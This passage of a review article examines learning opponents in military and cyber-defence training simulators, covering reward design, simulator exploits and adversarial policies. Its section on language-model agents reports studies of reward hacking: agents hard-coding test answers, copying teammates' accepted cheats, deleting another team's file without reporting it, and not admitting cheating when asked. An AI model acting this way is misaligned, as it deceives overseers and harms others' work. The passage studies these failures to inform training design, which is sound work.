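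The network then searched for a unit whose template was close enough to the new experience. If it found one, it shifted that template toward the experience, and features that varied between fights gradually disappeared from the template. Otherwise, it stored the experience in an unused unit.

Against an opponent that kept the original doctrine, the learner lost about 88% of its fights at the start, presumably because it was still experimenting. After 120 fights, it was winning about 93%.

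People were much harder to beat. The participants were two trainee pilots in their twenties and three retired combat pilots who consulted for the simulator's maker. Each flew against both the learning version and a fixed version, in random order and without knowing which was which. The learning version kept what it had learned from one pilot when it flew against the next.

After 15 fights against the trainees, the two versions were doing about equally well. Over the next 30, the learner's win rate rose while the fixed version's dropped by more than 10%. According to Toubman, the learner's win rate against the trainees peaked at 40%. Both win rates then fell, the learner's more slowly. The fixed version's decline suggests that the trainees were improving, or at least getting used to the simulator, so the learner could have been losing more often even as it got better. Teng and colleagues concluded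 that the trainees adapted much more efficiently than the learner did.

Toubman's summary gives the learner a win rate below 10% against experienced pilots, but in the original paper the learner's win rate stayed at 0% for almost the whole experiment. The 6.67% that appears near the end, equivalent to one fight in 15, is the fixed version's win rate. The learner did get somewhat better at surviving. After 60 fights, some began to end in a draw, and the experienced pilots' success rate eventually fell to around 70%.

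After each trial, the pilots also scored how often their opponent had seemed predictable, intelligent, skilful, challenging and adaptive. After each session, they ranked the two versions. Trainees scored the learning version better on all five qualities but ranked it as more predictable than the fixed version. Veterans found the learning version less intelligent and less skilful. They scored it as more adaptive but ranked it as less adaptive. The paper is inconsistent about which version they found more predictable. Experienced pilots could evidently fight a learning opponent for hours without being sure that it was learning.

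Five pilots are too few to support firm conclusions, and the two groups started their fights from different positions, which could explain part of the difference between them. The algorithm's rule for exploring may also have hurt its performance. It explored more when the success rate was low, which makes sense over a long series of simulated fights, but against a veteran who wins every time, this could keep the simulated opponent from ever settling on its best moves.

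The doctrine also limited what the fighter could learn, because the network represented every situation in the doctrine's terms. It could learn about unfamiliar combinations of those terms, but not about anything the doctrine had no term for.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Most newer combat agents use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the templates with a neural network of several layers. Three-quarters of the studies in Gorton and colleagues' survey use neural networks to represent behaviour. The network takes in numbers, such as the distance to the enemy, and multiplies them by adjustable weights at each layer. It outputs an action or an estimated value for each possible action.

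A weight in a neural network is only the strength of a connection between two units, whereas in dynamic scripting it belongs to a rule that people can read. Even the small network that learned to fly as a wingman in Strand and colleagues' experiment had 384 such connections, and nobody could identify a tactic from any one of them.

In deep Q-learning, a common version of the method, each update changes all the weights, written θ, at once:

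θ ← θ + α × error × ∇Q(s, a)

The error is the same as in the Q-learning rule above. The last term, the gradient, measures how much the estimate for this action would change if each weight changed slightly. When an action turns out better than expected, the update strengthens the weights that raise its estimate and weakens those that lower it.

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so it can apply what it learned in one to another. Strand and colleagues trained a wingman only with a leader that flew in a straight line, but afterwards the wingman could usually hold formation when the leader turned.

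Learning this way takes a lot of practice. The wingman needed about 1,290 hours of simulated flight to learn to hold formation, a task that involves no enemy. A computer ran these hours in 4 hours and 18 minutes, but a person flying eight hours a day would need more than five months. The wingman earned no reward for roughly the first 140 simulated hours. Before this training, the researchers ran 200 shorter trials to find good settings for the learning algorithm, and these trials used more simulated flight in total than the training itself.

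About half of the repeated runs also produced an agent that seemed to have learned nothing, probably because of unlucky random starting conditions. A developer who trains agents offline can discard the failures and keep the best agent, but if agents learn during a course, the trainees have to fly against whatever agents result, including the failures.

Updates can also make a good agent worse. To reduce this risk, proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Strand and colleagues used, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Even so, an instructor cannot assume that the latest version is better than yesterday's. These problems, along with the amount of practice the agents need, explain why developers usually train them offline and then freeze them.

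Frozen agents, which finish learning before they are used, can be formidable opponents. In 2020, eight companies entered such agents in a tournament of simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The winner went on to beat an expert human pilot.

A recent US Army experiment with a planning tool suggests that a training school may find it hard to retrain its opponents overnight. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) tried to train an agent to work out how a squad of about ten soldiers should attack another squad in a mock village. Squad leaders often have only hours to plan, so the learning had to finish within six hours on a single powerful desktop computer. With the simulation running at 50 times normal speed, the standard version took 3.8 hours. Its rewards levelled off, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett tried four variations of the method, and none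 reached the ratio of enemy kills to friendly survivors that would count as success.

Corbett now proposes starting from the squad leader's own plan and improving on it, though this is still untested. Learning from human examples can reduce the amount of data needed. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the thesis summary mentioned earlier, reports that models trained on 30 expert flights could reproduce a demanding manoeuvre. But an agent that only imitates has trouble once a fight goes beyond its examples. A small error takes it into a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it makes a bigger one. One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the new situations, then retrain the agent on the answers.

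### Forgetting, and opponents that will not stand still

When a neural network uses the same weights in different situations, learning about one can degrade what it learned about another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an opponent that has learned to intercept bombers and evade missiles might then spend two weeks with trainees who are practising missile attacks. The updates that improve its estimates for those fights also change weights it uses against bombers. Because no bombers appear, nothing corrects the resulting errors, and an instructor might discover them only when the next course reaches the bomber lesson.

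*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gives the risk of damaging existing abilities as one reason not to retrain language models on the games they play. Teng and colleagues' network was less exposed to this risk because it could store new experiences in new units, leaving the old ones unchanged.

A partial remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which the algorithm keeps drawing samples. If fights against bombers are still in the store, the agent keeps training on them. The buffer is mainly meant to reuse experiences and keep learning stable. Its size is limited, so old experiences eventually drop out.

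Replay is less helpful when the other side is learning too. The Q-learning rule assumes that an action will keep having roughly the same consequences in the same situation. In the missile lesson, an enemy may learn to fire early because trainees react late. Once the trainees start reacting sooner, the enemy's estimates are out of date. Gorton and colleagues note that each learning agent makes the environment unstable for the others, which makes learning fundamentally harder but also more realistic. The opponent in Teng and colleagues' study faced this problem, because the trainees improved faster than it did.

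An opponent that discards old experience quickly can keep up with a changing trainee but forgets more of what it has learned. Keeping that experience reduces forgetting, but the opponent then goes on preparing for how trainees used to behave. Developers can avoid the worst of this problem offline by training agents against copies of themselves, as several of the surveyed studies did, so that the difficulty rises as the agent improves. However, these copies may still have little in common with a human pilot.

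### A learned manager with scripted units

An agent has less to learn if people script most of its behaviour. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) tried this in Atlatl, a simple combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Two sides with six or nine units each fought on a 10-by-10 hexagon board. Each side scored points for damaging enemy units and holding cities, and lost points when the enemy did the same.

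A learned manager controlled each group of three units only by choosing which of 49 objective areas they should move to. Each area consisted of a hexagon and the two rings around it. The units followed scripts to move toward the area, attack any enemy that came within range on the way, and fight using a handwritten behaviour tree once they arrived. The manager chose again only after all its surviving units had reached the area.

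The managers trained with deep Q-learning for 10 million steps against a scripted opponent. The replay buffer held a million experiences, and the algorithm updated the network on 64 of them every four steps, so it used each experience about 16 times on average. The researchers trained five versions, each on its own set of ten randomly generated scenarios, and tested each version in 100,000 games against the same opponent. For comparison, they tested the script against itself and trained agents that controlled every unit directly.

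| Training run | Script only | Learned control of every unit | Learned manager with scripted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |

The figures are average scores. The combination outscored the script in every comparison, with an overall average of 490. The paper gives the script's overall average as −0.9, but the script's five results average 44.8, still far below the combination's average. The improvement ranged from about 130 points in the fourth run to more than 730 in the second.

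The comparison with the script is stronger evidence than the comparison with fully learned control that choosing where to fight is worth learning. The fully learned agents were still improving when their allotted training ended, and Black and Darken had not expected them to do well on a board this large.

However, the managers faced the same opponent and the same scenarios in the test as in training, so the results show how well they learned to beat one script. Teng and colleagues' 93% figure is a reason not to assume that people would be as easy to beat. The managers also did not learn during the test. Learning from people would be slow, because a side gets only 20 turns in a game and a manager may spend several of them waiting for its units to arrive.

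This arrangement offers instructors some of the same advantages as dynamic scripting. The units fight in ways that a person wrote, and the manager's orders can be shown on a map, although the network produces no explanation for them. As with dynamic scripting, approving each unit's script does not mean approving the operation that the manager builds from those scripts.

### Evolving opponents

The kind of evolutionary search that found tactics for a strategy game can also work on whole behaviour models. It combines parts of the models that do best in simulated fights, makes random changes (mutations), and tests the new generation. The resulting tactics can be quite unlike anything in the first generation, as long as each intermediate step scored well enough to be kept.

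Harrison, Worden and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation*, proposed using evolutionary search to build an enemy for each student. At Lockheed Martin, they evolved small programs that acted as the enemy's rules. While a student was training, the computer would run many battles, faster than real time, against a simulated version of that student and evolve ways to beat it. It would save the best rules in a separate memory for each student, and the enemy could follow the student from course to course. Separate memories would also keep one student's habits from overwriting what the enemy had learned about another.

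The published results fall well short of this plan. Early agents in a 3D battle learned only parts of their missions. The main test of the learning method was an exercise in doing tasks in the right order, not a fight. About 200 of 500 trials succeeded within 500 attempts, while about 24 had not succeeded after 10,000. A person cannot supply that many attempts, so the idea depends on simulating the student well. Harrison and colleagues did not test whether that was possible.

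Language models can now make the changes between generations less random. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a language model proposed mutations to strategies for a team game in which players defend territory. One new strategy simulated the next 1.5 seconds of movement in each of 23 directions before choosing one. Another pulled its defensive line back as it lost teammates. None of the starting strategies contained these mechanisms, although the first adapts a known method from robotics. A reviewer would recognise a retreating defensive line, but could not identify a tactic from changes to a few hundred network weights.

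### Language models that keep notes

A language model can change its tactics without any change to its weights. Its output depends on its context, the text it receives as input, which might include its orders, a description of the battle and notes on earlier fights. After a fight, the system prompts the model to describe what happened and suggest what to do differently. The model might write that the trainee always breaks left after a missile launch. The system adds this note to the context for the next fight, and the same model then aims to the left.

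*PillagerBench* (2025) applies this to teams of agents competing in the video game Minecraft. After every episode, one component reads the opposing team's chat log and updates a written hypothesis about that team's tactics, which the agents use in the next episode. This may be unrealistic for military training, since real enemies can rarely read each other's messages so easily. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar kind of memory to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies.

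The clearest measurements come from simpler games. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a language model played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. After each game, a separate note-writing model revised its hypotheses about the opponent and its rules for what to do. The researchers had trained the note-writer beforehand with reinforcement learning. These were the results in poker:

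| What the player received | Score |
|---|---|
| No notes | −1.36 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | −0.48 |
| Structured notes from an untrained note-writer | −0.23 |
| Free-form notes from a trained note-writer | 1.04 |
| Structured notes from a trained note-writer | 2.03 |

The best notes helped the player far more than a description of the opponent's actual strategy. A description still leaves the player to work out a response, while the notes also contained rules for action that had held up over several games. The adaptation took only a few games, few enough for a human trainee to play. But the opponent never changed its strategy, and much of the gain depended on training the note-writer offline. On another benchmark, where agents received a stream of tasks, notes from untrained models did not improve performance.

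Two-player games with no hidden information or chance are even simpler. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, agents playing such games reflected on individual moves and extracted rules from them. This improved on a strong baseline without changing the weights.

Notes can also make an agent perform worse. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested agents that drove a simulated car and could look up their earlier experiences, using ten different collections of starting experiences. Two kinds of memory beat an agent without memory in only one collection out of ten, and on average they made the driving worse. A written rulebook scored consistently with five collections, between 0.97 and 0.98, but its scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.98 with five new ones.

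If Jia and Li had tested only the luckiest collection, they would have reported that memory works. This is a reason to be cautious about the other results, and about any demonstration in which an opponent learns from a single group of trainees. The first few fights could leave the opponent with notes that make it perform worse.

Some systems use a language model to adapt during a fight but keep nothing afterwards. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) put a language model in charge of five agents whose learned policies were frozen. Every five seconds, it received a summary of the battle, including each side's health and how many agents were close to the enemy, and chose a strategy for the squad. The aim was to test whether the squad was more adaptive with the language model than without it. An opponent built this way could change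 its approach several times in one fight, then start the next trainee's fight with nothing carried over.

A supplier could truthfully say that an opponent's weights have not changed since the instructor approved it, even though its notes from yesterday's session make it fight differently today. To freeze such an opponent, the school also has to lock or erase its notes. An instructor can read the notes, delete a bad one and restore an earlier version within minutes. But because the notes are input to a neural network, an instructor who has read them may still not be able to predict what the model will do.

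Developers can also move experience from a model's notes into its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes methods that train a model to behave without its notes as it did with them. This saves space in the context, but the instructor can no longer read in the notes what the opponent has learned, and the model is again at risk of forgetting earlier learning.

### Attackers in cyber-defence training

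People who defend computer networks also train against simulated opponents. A scripted attacker is particularly unconvincing in this training because real intruders change their tools and targets as soon as defenders block them. A simulated attacker can imitate this with a set of goals and a library of techniques. If it loses contact with a computer it had broken into, it can infer that the defenders have found it, warn other simulated attackers and look for another way in.

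Most of what a simulated attacker does during an exercise is planning with known techniques, and the plan is lost when the exercise is reset. The attacker learns on the fly only if it keeps a record, for use in the next exercise, of which routes this group of defenders tends to leave open. Language models suit such attackers because much of the work is reading text and typing commands.

Realism and teaching can conflict in cybersecurity training, as they do in air combat training. A competent intruder takes the easiest route, so an instructor who has planned a lesson on fraudulent emails may have to stop the simulated attacker from using an unpatched server instead.

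## How agents learn the wrong tactics

Learning algorithms make an agent better at earning reward, which helps trainers only if the reward reflects what they want from the opponent. An agent can learn quickly and score well but still adopt tactics that no real force would use. This can happen because the reward function omits part of what the trainers want, or because the simulator has a flaw that the agent can exploit for reward. The agent may also have learned from only a few people and some lucky results, so its tactics work against hardly anyone else.

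### A robot that would not explore

*Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* (Petty, 2003) describes a simulated robot whose mission was to explore hostile terrain. Its control program learned to avoid damage by keeping the robot as still as the simulation's rules allowed, which helped it survive longer but defeated the purpose of the mission.

Some invented numbers show why an agent would learn this. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step it survives and has 100 steps left. Entering a new area carries a 20% chance of destruction. If the robot stays where it is, it collects 100 points. If it enters, it has an 80% chance of collecting those 100 points, plus whatever bonus B the designers pay for entering. Going in is worthwhile only if

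B + 0.8 × 100 > 100

so B has to be more than 20. With a bonus of 10 or 15 points, staying still is the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

Raising the bonus to fix this, say to 25 points, would give the robot a reason to delay, because it has less to lose as the steps run out. A 20% chance of destruction loses it 2 points on average with 10 steps left, and 0.2 on the last step. A robot that can choose when to enter the new area therefore does best by sitting still for 99 steps and then going in. This earns about 125 points on average, compared with 105 for going in immediately. An enemy fighter with a similar reward function might avoid the trainee until the last minute of the exercise.

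The discount factor, which designers usually think of as a technical setting, also determines whether the robot explores. At 0.9, a hundred future steps of survival are worth only about 10 points now, so any bonus above about 2 points would make the robot go out at once.

### What to reward a fighter for

The simplest reward function in air combat gives 1 for winning and 0 for anything else. Toubman calls this BIN-REWARD and points out that the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from a similar signal. The agent cannot collect points for lesser achievements, but it may have to try a great many combinations of actions before it wins at all.

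Designers often speed up learning with reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps that ought to lead to the goal. This can go wrong if the agent can earn the intermediate reward in a way that blocks the goal. Toubman cites an experiment by Popov and colleagues, who were teaching a robotic hand to stack blocks and rewarded it for grasping one. In one case the hand learned to grasp a block in a way that made stacking impossible.

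Several of the air combat reward functions that Toubman reviews could cause the same problem. Leuenberger and Wiering gave their agent up to 0.1 points per time step for altitude, to encourage it to stay airborne, and 5 points for each bullet that hit the enemy. Five hits destroyed the enemy aircraft, so an agent that cruised at maximum altitude for 250 steps would earn as many points as one that shot the enemy down. Whether this encourages the agent to cruise instead of attack depends on how long a fight lasts and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

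Yao and colleagues scored evolved behaviour models mainly on the outcome, with 0.7 for a win and a third of that for a draw. They added up to 0.2 for time spent untracked by enemy radars and missiles. A fighter that stayed out of reach until the fight ended in a draw could score about 0.43 out of 1 without firing a shot. Toubman objects to the safety term because one aircraft in a pair may need to put itself in danger so that the other can take a good shot.

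Toubman's own shaped function, DOMAIN-REWARD, scored a team as follows:

after a win: w₁ + w₂ × (1 − d) + w₃ × (1 − m)

after a defeat: w₂ × d + w₃ × m

Here *d* is the fraction of the ten-minute time limit that the fight lasted, *m* is the fraction of the team's missiles fired, and the w's weight each part. After a win, the calculation of *m* allows for the one missile that any victory requires. A quick win with a single missile scores highest. Among defeats, long fights in which the team fired often score higher, because a team that keeps creating chances to shoot should eventually hit something. But a team that evades until time runs out and fires all its missiles also earns the full w₂ + w₃.

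In Toubman's experiments, DOMAIN-REWARD did not produce better results than simply rewarding wins. Accounting for luck helped more. In the simulator, a missile that reaches its target after flying 63 km has a 90% chance of destroying it, compared with 10% after 71 km. An agent rewarded only for winning learns to avoid the better shot if it misses and to repeat the worse one if it hits, and may need many more fights to correct the mistake.

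The rule for updating weights could make this worse. In Toubman's version of dynamic scripting, a reward *r* between 0 and 1 changes the weight of each rule that contributed by

ΔW = max(100 × (r − 0.5), −25)

so a win adds 50 points and a defeat takes away 25. Toubman limited the penalty so that one unlucky defeat would not push a usually good rule out of selection. As a side effect, rules that win only 40% of their fights still gain weight. Their average change per fight is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 5 points, before the algorithm balances the total across the rulebase. If the reward were the 40% chance of success itself, each fight would cost these rules 10 points.

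Toubman's third function, AA-REWARD, takes the missile's probability of a kill into account so that the same behaviour always earns the same reward.

| Reward function | What it rewards | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIN-REWARD | Winning | Baseline |
| DOMAIN-REWARD | Winning, with extra for quick and economical wins, and something for long defeats with many shots | No improvement |
| AA-REWARD | The expected result of missile shots, with luck removed | 12.6% higher, with the same learning speed |

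Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues first reported this approach in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, where they suggested that it would also suit ground, naval and space combat.

None of the three functions measures how well an opponent trains people, which is its main purpose. Toubman defines the most desirable behaviour for a simulated aircraft as the behaviour with the greatest training value for the people who fly against it, and acknowledges that something like a missile's probability of a kill is only a proxy. To measure training value, researchers would first have to work out how an opponent's behaviour affects what trainees learn. Until they do, a 12.6% higher win rate is evidence that an opponent fights more effectively, but trainees may or may not learn more from it.

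An agent can infer its reward function from an expert's demonstrations, so nobody has to write the function by hand, but it may infer the wrong goal. An instructor who always turns away after firing could be protecting the aircraft, saving fuel or following the lesson plan, and the demonstrations may fit all three. Another method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted, so that the agent can behave more cautiously in unfamiliar situations. This makes sense for a self-driving car, but unexplained caution in a simulated enemy could be as unrealistic as recklessness.

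### Exploiting the simulator

Even a perfect reward function will mislead an agent if actions have the wrong consequences in the simulator. According to Petty, users of Joint Semi-Automated Forces (JSAF), a US military simulation, warned in a report on the system that learning systems might "optimize based on simulation anomalies rather than actual real world phenomena", though they called learning a major step forward for experiments. They also looked forward to running the whole experimental process in a closed loop without people, which would remove those most likely to notice an absurd tactic.

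Petty presents the motionless robot as an example of this danger, but it seems to be a better example of incomplete rewards, because nothing in the description suggests that the simulation was faulty. The two problems need different fixes. Rewarding the robot for exploring would get it moving, but changing the reward will not correct a badly modelled missile.

Toubman describes a clearer case, in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved agents to play Atari video games, using the score in each game as the reward. In one game, the agent found two bugs that let it score without limit, one of them previously unknown. Years of human play had evidently not exposed that bug, so testing by people does not guarantee that a simulator is free of such flaws.

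Military simulators also contain deliberate simplifications that an agent can exploit. In the one Toubman used, every missile launches successfully, and any missile that reaches its target after flying 50 km or less destroys it. Toubman notes that real air-to-air missiles are never completely reliable. An agent trained in this simulator could reasonably learn to fire one missile at close range and turn to the next target without checking the result. DOMAIN-REWARD would encourage this, because it gives a higher reward for economical wins. A trainee could then get used to an enemy that never fires a second missile at the same target.

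An expert watching an agent exploit a simplification in the simulator might see only a confident pilot. A reviewer would need to know how the simulator calculates hits to recognise that the tactic depends on that simplification. The tactic may fail as soon as the agent moves to another simulator. An opponent that keeps learning during a course may find such a tactic in the third week, after everyone has approved the opponent.

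### Learning from a few trainees

An opponent that learns from trainees sees a small and unusual sample of human behaviour. If an instructor has taught a class to break left after a missile launch, the opponent might see 36 left turns in 40 launches and learn to aim left. If the next class has learned to break right, the opponent will be wrong nine times out of ten, although its results against the first class gave no sign of a problem.

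Novices can also distort what an opponent learns, because they make mistakes that experienced pilots do not. Aptima, a company that works on AI opponents, notes in its article *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* that scripted opponents can be unable to respond to these mistakes. A learning opponent could find a response, but it might be a reckless attack that works only because the trainee has forgotten to look at the radar. The opponent would then use that attack against better pilots and lose until enough defeats had corrected it.

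Trainees could also mislead a learning opponent on purpose by choosing which habits it picks up, whereas they can only exploit the habits a scripted opponent already has. Suppose a course ends with a graded fight against an opponent that has been learning all week. During practice, a trainee might repeatedly fly into the path of a badly aimed missile so that the opponent learns to rely on that shot. Under Toubman's update rule, each deliberate defeat would add 50 points to the rules behind the bad shot, and the opponent would have to lose two honest fights to remove those points.

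Odd play can do similar damage even when no one loses on purpose. If a trainee spends an afternoon flying in circles to see what happens, the opponent trains against behaviour it is unlikely to face again. A school could leave such sessions out of the training data, but someone would have to recognise them, and a strange manoeuvre may be the kind of inventive play the school wants its opponents to face.

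### Adversarial policies

A frozen opponent cannot be taught this way, but a player can still search for behaviour that it handles badly. Researchers have automated this search by training one agent specifically to beat another, and they call the result an adversarial policy. The attacking agent cannot inspect or alter the victim's network, or change its sensor readings. It can only act in the shared environment, where it learns to create situations that the victim's training did not prepare it for.

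An attacking agent's methods may look nothing like good play. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes an earlier attack in which one simulated robot had to stop another from getting past. The attacker learned to fall over and curl into a ball. Most opponents would have gone around it, but seeing it made the victim unstable. The attackers in that earlier work needed only 3% as many training time steps as their victims.

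The victims had learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Although the copies are always looking for ways to win, self-play can leave an agent vulnerable because it teaches the agent to deal only with situations that its own style of play creates. Those situations did not include a ball on the floor, so the victims had not learned to deal with one.

Czempin and Gleave tested such attacks in two simple games. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid with obstacles, and each scores a point for hitting the other with a beam of light. The researchers trained five victims through self-play for 25 million steps each, froze them, and trained three attackers against each. On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating its victim, less than 60% of the victim's training. The difficulty varied a great deal between victims, and some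 were hard to beat.

In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor must infer it from the defender's behaviour. The attack failed in the original version. The researchers then let the agents send each other signals that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would have ignored the signals, but attackers playing as the defender scored almost twice as much as the ordinary self-play defender. The attack worked with 50 or more possible signals and failed with fewer than 25. Developers who give a simulated opponent more information about the battle may therefore also give trainees more ways to confuse it.

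The most direct defence is to train the victim against the attacker that beat it. According to Czempin and Gleave, researchers who tried this produced an agent that could handle that attacker but lost to a newly trained one and got worse against normal opponents. A simulated opponent that tries to repair its weaknesses by learning from the trainees who find them might likewise learn to stop one trick but remain open to the next, and fly worse against everyone else.

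Czempin and Gleave tried training the agent against a population of opponents instead. The opponents shared a design and a goal, but each started from different random weights. The researchers alternated between training the opponents against the agent and training the agent against all the opponents. They hoped a new attacker would probably resemble one the agent had already met.

In Laser Tag, attackers took almost twice as many steps to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents as they did to beat one trained through self-play. This defence took a lot of computation because each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent did, and adding opponents helped less and less as the population grew. When the attackers kept training for up to 50 million steps, they eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Their results against the self-play agents got worse over the same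 period, possibly because training against those agents was unstable. In Simple Push, two opponents protected the agent about as well as 16 did, perhaps because the game allows only a few basic strategies.

Trainees could find an opponent's weaknesses without playing 15 million steps against it, because people learn from far fewer attempts than these attackers, as Teng and colleagues' trainees did. A trainee who finds a weakness can also quickly describe it to the rest of the class. Air combat allows many more strategies than Simple Push, so an opponent may need a large and varied population to train against. Limiting how often an attacker can play against the agent, as Czempin and Gleave suggest, would not help much because trainees need to practise against it.

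### Language-model agents that cheat

Recent studies of language models have added much more evidence of agents finding shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents in the following studies did programming, computer and cybersecurity tasks. None was an opponent in a training simulator, but similar models could control such an opponent and keep notes on what had worked.

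*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to alter the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest.

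In one experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' submitted programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it passed the visible tests. Although the models' weights never changed, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the label. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, and some still used it after it was rejected. When an AI reviewer judged the programs, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

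Vaid also found that the habit sometimes carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a new agent tackled the second problem with only notes from its predecessor. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

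If one simulated aircraft wins by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, and its team's shared log of past fights marks this as a success, the others could copy it in the next fight. An instruction to follow doctrine might not prevent this, since agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though all of them had been told not to. However, those agents could not pass every test honestly, whereas a simulated fighter usually has a legitimate way to win. When an honest agent explained the problem in the team chat, the number of cheats in one experiment fell from 54 out of 84 to 18, although warnings did much less once the agents' shared record had labelled a cheat as accepted.

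The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The security company Gray Swan publishes a broader comparison of AI models, based on its own tests, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the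 deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, while the same company's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A school that replaced the model behind its opponents could therefore get very different behaviour, even with the same supplier and the same instructions. The exact figures are uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. That model never cheated in Vaid's test with an accepted cheat in view, so good behaviour on one set of tasks does not guarantee it on another.

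Cybersecurity tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, come closer to the work of a simulated intruder. Models had to find a hidden "flag" in a computer system, and AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In a cyber-defence exercise, an opponent that did this might attack the software running the exercise instead of the network the trainees were defending.

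AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not always admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, an instructor who wants to know how a language-model opponent won should check the recording of the fight as well as asking the model.

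## What a learning opponent does to the people it trains

A simulated opponent can undermine training even when the simulator is accurate and the opponent earns its reward as intended. Petty argued this in 2003, when researchers regularly called for simulated forces that could learn, often on the ground that any intelligent system should. Petty asked what such a force might learn and how that would affect the people and studies that relied on it.

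### Petty's four categories

Petty sorts behaviour into nested sets. The smallest contains whatever the programmers originally gave the CGF. A larger set contains everything that the doctrine of the represented force allows, and a still larger one everything that a human might plausibly do. All other behaviour is non-human. After a period of learning, the CGF falls into one of four categories, depending on how far out its new behaviour lies. In the missile lesson, they might look like this:

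| Category | What the CGF has learned | What the enemy fighter might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing new | Fires from long range and turns away, as programmed |
| Improved | New behaviour, all of it within doctrine | Picks a better moment to fire and turn |
| Altered | Some behaviour outside doctrine, but all plausibly human | Charges in to use its gun, which its air force forbids |
| Martian | Some behaviour that is not plausibly human | Switches between attack and retreat several times a second |

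The name "Martian" refers both to a planet without people and to the Roman god of war, because inhuman behaviour can be very good at winning. Petty's example is a learning program that won a space battle tournament by designing a fleet quite unlike any that people had produced. Petty also admits that human and inhuman behaviour are hard to tell apart. People in combat sometimes override even the instinct to survive, so almost any single action could be human. The clearest cases of inhuman behaviour may be those that need more calculation than a person could manage.

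Changes in behaviour were already a practical problem in 2003. Petty cites developers who trained simulated soldiers with Q-learning and found that conditions in the learning environment could lead the soldiers to break doctrine.

How much any of this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Training teaches people. Analysis answers a specific question, such as whether a new weapon is effective, by repeating a battle and changing as little else as possible. Experimentation is more open-ended, and may explore how a force could use weapons that nobody has built. Unchanged behaviour affects none of them. For the other categories, Petty lists these benefits and drawbacks:

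| Category | Training | Analysis | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Better opponents and more varied experience, but less training control and a costly learning phase | Better tactics, but results that are hard to repeat or explain, and a costly learning phase | Better tactics and a richer experiment, but results that are hard to explain, and a costly learning phase |
| Altered | More varied experience, but less training control and breaches of doctrine | No benefit, the same problems with results, and breaches of doctrine | A richer experiment, but results that are hard to explain, and breaches of doctrine |
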